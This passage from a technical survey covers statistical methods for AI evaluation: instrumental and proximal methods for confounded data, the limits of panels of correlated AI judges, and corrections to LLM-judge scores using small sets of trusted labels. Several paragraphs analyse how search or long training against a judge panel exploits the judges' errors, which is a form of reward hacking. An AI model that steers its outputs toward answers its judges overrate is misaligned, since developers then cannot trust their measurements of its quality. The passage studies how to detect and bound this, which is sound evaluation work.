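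The method fails if the proxies are related for some reason other than the confounder. For example, users in one country may share a way of writing and a habit of giving high ratings. The proxies also need to vary in enough ways to capture the confounder, so two yes/no proxies cannot separate three types of user. As with the exclusion restriction, developers have to argue for the central assumptions from what they know about the data.

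### Decisions over several steps

Economists and computer scientists have extended these methods to problems that involve a series of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an engine that an operator can keep or replace. The engine has a hidden grade, which is bad half the time and good otherwise. Its chance of deteriorating is 70% when the grade is bad and 30% when it is good, so an operator who kept the engine regardless of grade would see it deteriorate 50% of the time. But in the records, the operator was three times as likely to keep the engine when the grade was bad, so kept engines deteriorated 60% of the time. A planner who relied on the records would value a sensible maintenance policy at 4.74 instead of 5.34, because the error carries forward into every later step.

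An instrument can correct these estimates if it affects what happens next only through the action, a condition called exclusion. Rawat describes a study of newborns by Liao and colleagues, in which doctors send the sickest to intensive care for reasons the data don't fully record. The instrument is travel time to a specialist hospital, which affects the chance of admission. Exclusion would fail if families who live near such hospitals also have healthier babies or better care afterwards.

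In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) use a new instrument at each step to learn a policy from past data. They tested the method on simulated records of kidney transplant patients. Their results require the hidden confounders to be memoryless, which rules out a hidden condition that persists from one step to the next. A coding agent's work often violates this assumption, because an unrecorded fact such as the client's old software affects the task throughout.

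Proximal methods can handle hidden conditions that persist. Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, consider records of decisions by people who had information missing from the data, such as teachers who chose a curriculum with a student's personality in mind. Observations from before the decision and from the time of the decision can serve as two proxies for the hidden condition. The method then estimates how well a new policy would have done. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the doctor always knew whether a patient had diabetes, but the data included this only some of the time. Rawat reports that the proximal estimates ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases in which simpler methods failed.

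Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, give an algorithm for finding a good policy rather than evaluating a given one. It computes a range of plausible values for each policy and picks the policy with the highest lower bound. This guards against choosing a policy that looks good only because the data contain little information about it. They prove that the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded cases, so halving the gap takes about four times as many cases. The data must include enough cases that resemble what the best policy would do.

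Rawat compared several methods on simulated data about a shop that offers discounts more often when customers are already inclined to buy. The simple estimate exaggerated the benefit of discounts, and the exaggeration grew with the confounding. The instrumental and proximal estimates both had little bias, but the instrumental ones varied more from sample to sample. The simulation was built to satisfy every assumption of both methods. Records of engineers' work with coding tools would be a harder test because an engineer's earlier and later observations often come from the same faulty log, in which case the two proxies would share its errors.

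## Combining several imperfect judges

A second set of tests can serve as an instrument to correct for noise in the first if the errors in the two sets are unrelated. With three judges whose errors are unrelated, developers can work out how accurate each judge is without ever learning which programs are good.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three AI judges score a large number of programs, and write judge j's score as

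Y_j = a_j V + e_j.

V is the program's true value, a_j is how strongly the judge's scores respond to it, and e_j is the judge's error. If the errors are unrelated to V and to one another, the scores of judges 1 and 2 move together only because both respond to V, so their covariance is a₁a₂ · Var(V). The same holds for the other pairs, and therefore

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) · Cov(Y₁, Y₃) / Cov(Y₂, Y₃) = a₁² · Var(V).

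The right-hand side is the part of judge 1's variance that comes from true value. Suppose each judge's scores have variance 1, and the covariances are 0.6 for judges 1 and 2, 0.4 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.3 for judges 2 and 3. Judge 1's reliability ratio is then 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.45 for judge 2 and 0.2 for judge 3. Two judges would not be enough, because one covariance can't determine two reliability ratios.

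Suppose judges 2 and 3 also give confident comments higher scores, which raises their covariance from 0.3 to 0.6. The formula then gives 0.4 for judge 1, 0.9 for judge 2 and 0.4 for judge 3. Developers would trust judge 2 most, although less than half of the variance in its scores comes from value. They could not detect this mistake from the three covariances. With a fourth judge, they could detect some shared errors, because the six covariances would no longer be consistent with one another, but they could not detect an error that affects all four judges in proportion to their response to value.

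The standard tool for combining verdicts such as pass and fail is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each program has an unobserved true category, and that each judge has some probability of giving each verdict for each true category. Fitting starts from a guess at the categories, such as the majority verdicts. It then estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each category for every program, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

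The combined verdict can go against the majority. Suppose half the programs are correct, judge A is right 90% of the time, and judges B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A passes a program and the other two fail it, the probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the program is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is wrong, so the program is correct with probability 80%. The model would fit the data equally well with "correct" and "wrong" swapped throughout and every judge worse than chance, so its users have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

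Multiplying the probabilities also requires conditional independence. Once we fix the true category, one judge's verdict must tell us nothing about another's.

### How many judges a panel is worth

AI judges trained on similar data are unlikely to meet this condition, because the same answers tend to fool them. If the errors of J judges each have variance σ², and pairs of errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. Independent judges would bring it down to σ²/J, so the panel is worth only

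J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10/5.5 = 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind can never bring the number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges on RewardBench, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families did not make their errors independent. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and the average between different models was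 still 0.24.

The effective number describes the average error but gives little information about how often all the judges are wrong at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a proof by Chen that pairwise correlations can't determine this. For example, suppose each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time, and each pair is wrong together 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.25. The chance that all three are wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. If it is 0%, the majority is wrong 24% of the time, more often than a single judge, but if it is 8%, the majority is wrong only 8% of the time.

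### Asking one judge many times

Developers also query a single AI judge repeatedly and combine its answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this practice with 52,500 judgements from seven models. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item under each of three prompts. Their judgements were compared with human labels, which were treated as correct. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgements of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

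The numbers of acceptances out of ten cluster at zero and ten, whereas they would follow a binomial distribution if the judgements were independent given the truth. A model that assumes independence can fit so much unanimity only by estimating that the judge is very accurate. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the model underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

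Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each item has its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution between 0 and 1, and the ten judgements of that item are independent given that chance. The chance averages ε₀ for wrong answers and 1 − ε₁ for right ones, and the correlation ρ controls how much it varies between items.

Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 15% of wrong answers (ε₀) and rejects 10% of right ones (ε₁). A single acceptance makes the odds 6 to 1 that the answer is right. Ten independent acceptances would make them 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, ten acceptances give odds of only about 10 to 1, because the judge accepts nearly 9% of wrong answers all ten times.

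On the balanced dataset, the new model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value about 90% of the time. The model needs at least five judgements per item. With four, two different sets of values can fit the same counts: half the answers are right, with ε₀ = 15%, ε₁ = 10% and ρ = 0.5, or a quarter are right, with ε₀ = 38%, ε₁ = 5% and ρ = 0.71. Even with ten judgements, the model estimates the error rates poorly when the correlation is very high. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and error rates that summed to 0.25, a maximum-likelihood version underestimated the sum by 0.19 on average.

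Its success also depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. When this gap exceeded 0.8, the model ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time. In the seven combinations where the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, the model ranked wrong answers above right ones.

### Disagreement and shared error

When judges disagree, developers often take it as a sign that the panel's score is unreliable. Afrin and Shihab show what this sign misses. Put the judges on a common scale, so that every a_j is 1, and split each error into a part b that all the judges share and a part u_j of the judge's own. Measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Then

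expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Disagreement does not include the shared error, which moves every score and the mean by the same amount. As with biased labels, averaging does not remove this error, so the panel's average error has variance Var(b) + Var(u)/J. A panel that disagrees more can therefore have a lower error variance. For example, if a panel of four judges has Var(b) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, its disagreement is 0.15 and its error variance is 1.05. If another panel of four has Var(b) = 0 and Var(u) = 2, its disagreement is 1.5 and its error variance is 0.5.

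No calculation using only the scores can separate the judges' shared error from true value. Let h be any quantity that varies between answers, such as the confidence of their comments. If true value V and shared error b fit the scores, then V + h and b − h fit them equally well, since the sum is unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether confident answers are better or every judge overrates confidence. The three-judge formula has the same problem, because an equal shared error adds Var(b) to every covariance between judges, and the formula counts it as variance in true value.

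Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a search can exploit errors that vary between answers to the same prompt. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with that variance. If developers keep the highest-scoring of K answers, the panel overrates the winner by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, leaving aside any constant error for the prompt. The winner's true value falls short of the best answer's by at most twice this amount on average. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limits on the overstatement are:

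| Judges | v | Best of 100 answers | Best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

A panel of unlimited size that searches 10,000 answers has the same limit as a single judge that searches 100. Typical results are better than these upper limits. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search size, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of value never exceeded 12%.

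The guarantee fails for heavy-tailed errors. It covers searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each adjustment. Long training against the panel can break this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the judges score inaccurately.

### One anchor or two

To measure shared error, developers need outside evidence of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A common choice is a stronger judge outside the panel. Suppose its score is V + η, where the error η has variance τ² and is unrelated to the panel's errors. Subtracting the anchor's score from each judge's score leaves e_j − η. Every judge's measured error contains the same −η, which adds τ² to every variance and covariance. Noise in the anchor therefore looks the same as error shared by the whole panel, and it doesn't change the disagreement between the judges.

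A second anchor with an independent error removes the false part. Developers measure the panel's average error once against each anchor and take the covariance of the two results:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē),

where ē is the panel's average error. The reasoning is the same as for using a second reading as an instrument. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single anchor with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, and two anchors gave 0.62.

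The anchors must be independent of each other and must not share the panel's errors. If both anchors share the panel's bias toward confident answers, subtracting either one cancels that bias, and the estimated shared error can be zero. An exact check of the answer and a held-out judge make a more credible pair than two similar language models.

The experiments on real models show how hard such pairs are to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that both track quality and have independent errors should correlate positively, so this pair was unsuitable for the open-ended prompts. In another test, four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That estimate relied on a single learned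 anchor, whose noise may have made the panel look worse than it was.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed limit on the harm from search when scores fall within a fixed range. They calculated it for GSM8K, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, compared with a typical variance estimate of 0.017. The limit was no tighter than the range of the scale, and a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

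Three pairs of training runs gave little support for using disagreement to choose training data. Policies trained on the prompts with the most disagreement scored 0.023 higher on average than policies trained on random prompts, but the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) was too wide to show whether the method helps.

### Assumptions that separate quality from shared error

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a method that does separate quality from shared confounders using the judges' scores. It doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the proof lets the shared error take any form and CARE restricts its form. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, makes four assumptions:

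- Scores, quality and confounders jointly follow a bell-curve distribution, with few hidden factors and few direct links between judges.
- The hidden factors are independent of one another and differ in strength.
- The factors' links to the judges are orthogonal. If we multiply two factors' links judge by judge and add up the products, the total is zero.
- The strongest shared factor is quality.

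The method inverts the covariance matrix of the scores and splits the result into a part for direct links between judges and a part for the hidden factors. It then weights the judges by their links to the strongest factor.

Orthogonality rules out the error in Afrin and Shihab's proof. If every judge responds positively to quality, a confounder that raises all their scores equally cannot be orthogonal to quality, but one that affects judges differently can be. Suppose quality affects two judges' scores with strengths 2 and 1, and length affects them with strengths 1 and −2. The plain average of their scores depends on length, but giving the first judge twice the weight of the second removes that dependence. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors in the weights if the factors differ clearly in strength.

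CARE-Tensor, the version of CARE for categorical variables, does not require orthogonality. It assumes that quality and the confounder each have two possible values, and that the judges fall into three groups whose scores are independent once both values are fixed. The four combinations of values must also produce distinct enough patterns of scores. The average scores for each combination can then be calculated from averages of products of three scores, one from each group. To identify which combinations represent good quality, CARE again uses the strongest shared direction or a few answers with human labels.

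Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. On all six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD came closest to the human ratings. The largest improvement they highlight is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback compared with majority voting. Compared with plain averaging, the reduction was 9%. The table gives accuracy on the six datasets with two categories.

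| Dataset | Averaging | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

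One version of CARE or the other beat every alternative on five of the six. But CARE-SVD did worse than averaging on three, so developers need a way to choose between the versions. Zhao and colleagues also used some ground truth to tune CARE's settings, on a validation set of 15% of the data.

One test of CARE planted a confounder by adding two simple programs, sensitive to length or keywords, to a panel of ten AI judges and two people. CARE-SVD found a second factor with a link of 0.74 to the length program and less than 0.08 to either person. The factor also had a link of 0.60 to one small AI judge, which suggests that this judge was rewarding length too. This is good evidence that CARE can find a bias that only some judges have.

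The assumption that quality is the strongest factor can also fail. In a simulation where most judges' scores responded only to the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of judges and some labelled examples to identify quality.

Afrin and Shihab compared CARE-SVD with five other ways to combine five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and each method picked one. CARE-SVD picked a correct answer for 9.2% of the problems, the plain average for 10.0% and the best single judge for 7.5%. A perfect method would have reached 36.7%. No method differed significantly from the plain average. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct,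 so this test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for CARE-SVD.

### Putting outside knowledge into the model

Developers who know something about how the errors arise can build that knowledge into the model. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat the true outcome as a hidden variable and model how the recorded proxy depends on it. The data don't identify some parameters of this relationship, so they give those parameters prior distributions based on outside knowledge.

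One example is predicting diabetes from records of who has been diagnosed. Earlier research estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. The diagnosis records alone could not have provided these figures. If 10% of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates would be about 14% for the uninsured and 12% for the insured. The model makes this kind of correction for individuals by assuming that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. Its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on blood tests, whereas ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

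One simulation used arrests as a proxy for crime. When the priors were centred on the true values, the measurement model predicted crime better than ordinary regressions on arrests. When the prior for the link between policing and crime was wrong, the model became less accurate, and its errors varied with how heavily the police patrolled each neighbourhood. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true crime rate, so researchers can't check that prior against it.

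Developers could use the same approach with a panel of AI judges. If they believe that all their judges overrate confident programs by 0.3, they can subtract 0.3 from those programs' scores. If they know only that the bias is between 0.1 and 0.5, adding more judges of the same kind will not narrow that range.

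## Correcting evaluations with a small set of trusted labels

Suppose developers know only that their judges overrate confident programs by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Checking some of the programs properly can settle the figure, but adding more judges won't. A trusted label is an expensive judgement that developers treat as the truth, such as an engineer's verdict after an hour with a program. Suppose an assistant has written 10,000 programs. An AI judge can mark them all for a few dollars, but engineers have time for only 200. Developers can combine the two sets of marks to estimate how often the assistant is right. To change what the assistant learns, they would also need audits during training.

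### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the share of programs that are correct. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct programs that it passes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong programs that it fails. It passes some programs of both kinds, so its pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of the programs, the true rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

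Without the correction, this judge's pass rates are too high for weak assistants and too low for strong ones. An assistant that is right 20% of the time gets a pass rate of 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. Differences between assistants shrink to 60% of their true size, for the same reason that flipped labels shrink the effect of a feature.

Developers have to estimate the two error rates from trusted labels, and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any mistake in those estimates. Suppose the judge has marked a very large number of programs, and the developers have trusted labels for 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. The corrected estimate of 50% then has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the developers ignored the judge and had engineers check 200 randomly chosen programs, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

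Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong programs must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

### Rare violations

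The correction works worst for rare events, which are often what safety evaluations try to count. Suppose 1% of an assistant's outputs break a safety rule, and a judge flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the acceptable outputs. It flags 2.88% of all outputs, and more than two thirds of those flags are false. The estimated violation rate depends heavily on what developers believe about the false flags:

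| Assumed share of acceptable outputs flagged | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3% | Below zero |

With 200 trusted labels on acceptable outputs, the standard error of the false-flag rate is one percentage point, so ordinary sampling error could give the developers any of the estimates in this table. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point would take about 20,000 labels. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the developers thought the judge caught 80% of violations when it actually caught 90%, they would estimate a violation rate of 1.1%. If they can't measure the false-flag rate well enough, they can only put bounds on the violation rate.

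### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Write Y for the trusted label and Ŷ for the judge's mark. For any judge, however bad,

average of Y = average of Ŷ + average of (Y − Ŷ).

The average trusted label across all programs equals the judge's average mark plus the average gap between the two (trusted label minus judge's mark). The judge marks every program, so its average is known, and a random subsample with trusted labels gives an unbiased estimate of the average gap. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 programs. Engineers check 200 of them, chosen at random, and pass 98, while the judge passed 117 of the same 200. The average gap is −19/200, or −9.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 50.5%. The same calculation works for ratings on any scale.

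Its precision depends on how much the gap varies between programs. If the judge is poor, the gap can vary more than the trusted labels do, and adding the judge makes the estimate worse. This happens with a judge that is right 70% of the time on both correct and wrong programs when half the programs are correct. A tuned version avoids the problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the subsample).

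With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When the judge has marked a very large number of programs, the best λ is the slope from a regression of the trusted labels on the judge's marks. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, that slope is 0.625 when half the programs are correct. With 200 trusted labels:

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of trusted labels used alone |
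|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 points | 120 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points | 263 |
| Tuned version | 2.8 points | 320 |

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the trusted labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though labels from a random subsample are also direct evidence about the assistant.

*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference is a form of an older method for medical studies in which researchers measure a surrogate for every patient but the true outcome for only some. That literature also suggests improving prediction-powered inference by replacing the judge's score with the expected trusted label given that score and other recorded features.

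Developers can check some outputs at higher rates than others, as long as they know each output's chance of being checked and divide each gap by that chance. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for text analysis in social science, builds on this principle. Unequal sampling works well when violations are rare. Suppose the judge in the safety example flags 288 of 10,000 outputs, including 90 of the 100 violations. The developers check all 288, along with a random 500 of the other 9,712. Each violation they find among the 500 counts as about 19. Most of the time they will find none or one, which gives an estimate of 0.9% or 1.1%. The standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for 788 labels spread evenly over all outputs.

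### How the corrections perform with few labels

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with pass/fail marks and trusted labels for a random subsample, ordinary prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no standard method beats its tuned version. They ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had trusted labels. The corrected 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, or more often for Rogan–Gladen. But when the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference. With 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased.

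Lee and colleagues likewise found good coverage for Rogan–Gladen intervals in simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 trusted labels. Intervals from the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true pass rate, except near the few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

Chen and colleagues ran a test on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, treating the human votes as the trusted labels. They kept 41 to 49 votes for each pair of chatbots and let an AI judge decide the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% intervals nearly always covered the true win rate in one case and never did in several others. The tuned intervals had close to the right coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they barely narrowed down a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

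The tuned result is less impressive than it sounds, because 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. The judges in this test agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, so their judgments contained little information for a correction to use.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judge and the trusted labels, m trusted labels out of N outputs are worth

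m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

labels used alone. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the trusted labels worth about one and a half times as many, and below 0.2 the judge was hardly worth including. Arawjo recommends at least 30 trusted labels for each system under comparison and treats 15 as the minimum, because earlier work found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few. The engineers' sample also has to be separate from any examples used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look better on the sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

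### Carrying a correction over to a new system

Developers test new versions often and would like to reuse old trusted labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Reusing old labels with prediction-powered inference requires the average gap between the judge's labels and the trusted labels to stay the same, and that gap usually changes when the success rate does.

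Suppose the old assistant was right 70% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 72% of its programs, so the average gap was −2 points. The new assistant is right 50% of the time. The table compares the estimates both when the judge's error rates are unchanged and when the new assistant's mistakes are harder to spot.

| Share of the new assistant's wrong programs that the judge fails | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen, old labels | Average gap, old labels | Average gap, new random labels |
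|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as before | 60% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 68% | 50% |

With old labels, Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer in the first row and a badly wrong one in the other. New labels from a random subsample give the right answer on average in both rows. Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen using simulations of the kind of change in the first row, in which the judge's error rates are fixed by construction.

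A judge's error rates depend on what kinds of mistake the system it evaluates makes. If an assistant stops writing programs with obvious bugs, the bugs that remain are subtle, and the judge's specificity falls even though the judge hasn't changed. The votes that Chen and colleagues analysed suggest such variation. When people preferred Claude Opus 4's opponent, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74% of the time if the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% if it was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% if it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only 20 to 30 votes, so some of the difference is chance. Still, a developer who had calibrated the judge on one of these pairs would have had little reason to trust it on another.

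### Accurate judges and false differences

A judge that agrees with people most of the time may still need correction, though developers often argue otherwise. Suppose two assistants write equal numbers of programs and each is right half the time. The judge marks 95% of all the programs correctly, but all its mistakes are wrong programs that it passes from assistant B, whose comments sound more confident. These mistakes make up 10% of B's programs, so B appears to be right 60% of the time and A 50%. If another judge with the same accuracy made all its mistakes by failing correct programs from B, B would appear to be right 40% of the time.

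Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found reversals like this in economic research. They had language models label texts such as financial headlines and descriptions of bills in the US Congress, then used the labels in regressions. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size of the estimated effects, their statistical significance and sometimes their sign. High scores on general benchmarks did not prevent this, because the estimates depend on whether the labeling errors on these particular texts are related to the other variables in the regression. They propose using a small validation sample to find the errors and correct for them. The corrected estimates were often more precise than those from the validation sample alone.

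Closer agreement between judge and human can even make false findings more common. Arawjo simulated judges that favoured one of two equally good systems, and used their raw scores to test for a difference between the systems. For ratings on a short scale, false findings were most frequent when agreement on standard measures was 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because less random noise in a judge's scores makes its bias easier to detect, and the test can't distinguish that bias from a real difference. With pass/fail marks, closer agreement did reduce the risk, but in one setting false findings still occurred 37% of the time at an agreement score of 0.81.

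In another of Arawjo's simulations, a tool for practising job interviews gives users written feedback. New style rules in its prompt improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten it, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The change estimated from the judge's raw scores was −0.08 points. Correction with 15 trusted labels for each version raised the estimate to 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and didn't require knowing that length was the problem. The agreement score in that example was 0.83.

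### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, combine these ideas into a procedure for comparing several policies, with a test of whether old labels still apply. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary prompt;
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed;
- the same model with a modified prompt;
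- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- an adversarial policy that wrote deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers.

GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, served as the trusted labels.

The procedure uses trusted labels for a sample of the base policy's answers to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected trusted score. The curve never falls, so a higher judge score never lowers the expected trusted score. A second version also takes the answer's length into account. For each policy, the procedure then applies the curve to the judge's scores, averages the results and adds the average gap from the labelled sample.

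Landesberg and Narayan report that, with 5% of answers labelled, the procedure ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score every answer. The average across all their settings, including some with only 500 prompts, was 94%. The gain in ranking was modest because the judge's raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, which is easy to place last.

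The gain was much larger for the policies' actual scores. Correction reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 50 repetitions, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value, because they accounted for chance variation between prompts, which is tiny with thousands of answers, but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that used the fitted curve but treated it as exact contained the true value between 15% and 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to about 95% by refitting the curve to 2,000 random resamples of the data, which shows how much the curve could have differed with other labels.

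They also tried to score the new policies without generating new answers, by giving more weight to the base policy's old answers that a new policy would likely write. This ordered only 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. Few of the old answers resembled what the new policies would write.

#### The transport test

To check whether the curve still applies to a new policy, developers collect 50 to 200 trusted labels for that policy's answers and test whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero. This average equals the error in the policy's estimated score. Three of the four new policies passed. The unhelpful one failed with an average gap of −0.31, which means the curve overestimated its score by almost a third of the scale. The base policy's answers had been much better at the same judge scores. The procedure reports no score for a policy that fails, although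 this one still ranked last. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, and the test detected that too.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will miss an average error of 0.04 about 70% of the time, and good policies may differ by less than 0.04. The test also misses errors that cancel in the average, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones. More labels cost more money. Labelling only 5% of the base policy's answers gives a fourteenfold saving, but adding 200 labels for each of the four other policies would reduce it to about tenfold.

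Landesberg and Narayan compared their procedure with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers with human votes. When the labelled sample and the test data came from the same population, their intervals were about a ninth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's, partly because Rogan–Gladen reduces each score to a yes or no. But when they chose the labelled sample so that the first answer won 30% or 70% of the time, instead of the usual 51%, their estimates were off by 0.14 and Rogan–Gladen's by less than 0.01. Only the mix of winners changed in that test, so the judge's error rates did carry over from the labelled sample to the test data.

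The main experiment has a larger weakness, since it used GPT-5's labels as the truth. Its results show that the procedure can predict those labels cheaply. A bias that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano share would cancel out of the average difference between their labels, as it does when an anchor shares a panel's bias, and the corrected intervals would be narrow but in the wrong place.

### Trusted labels that are wrong

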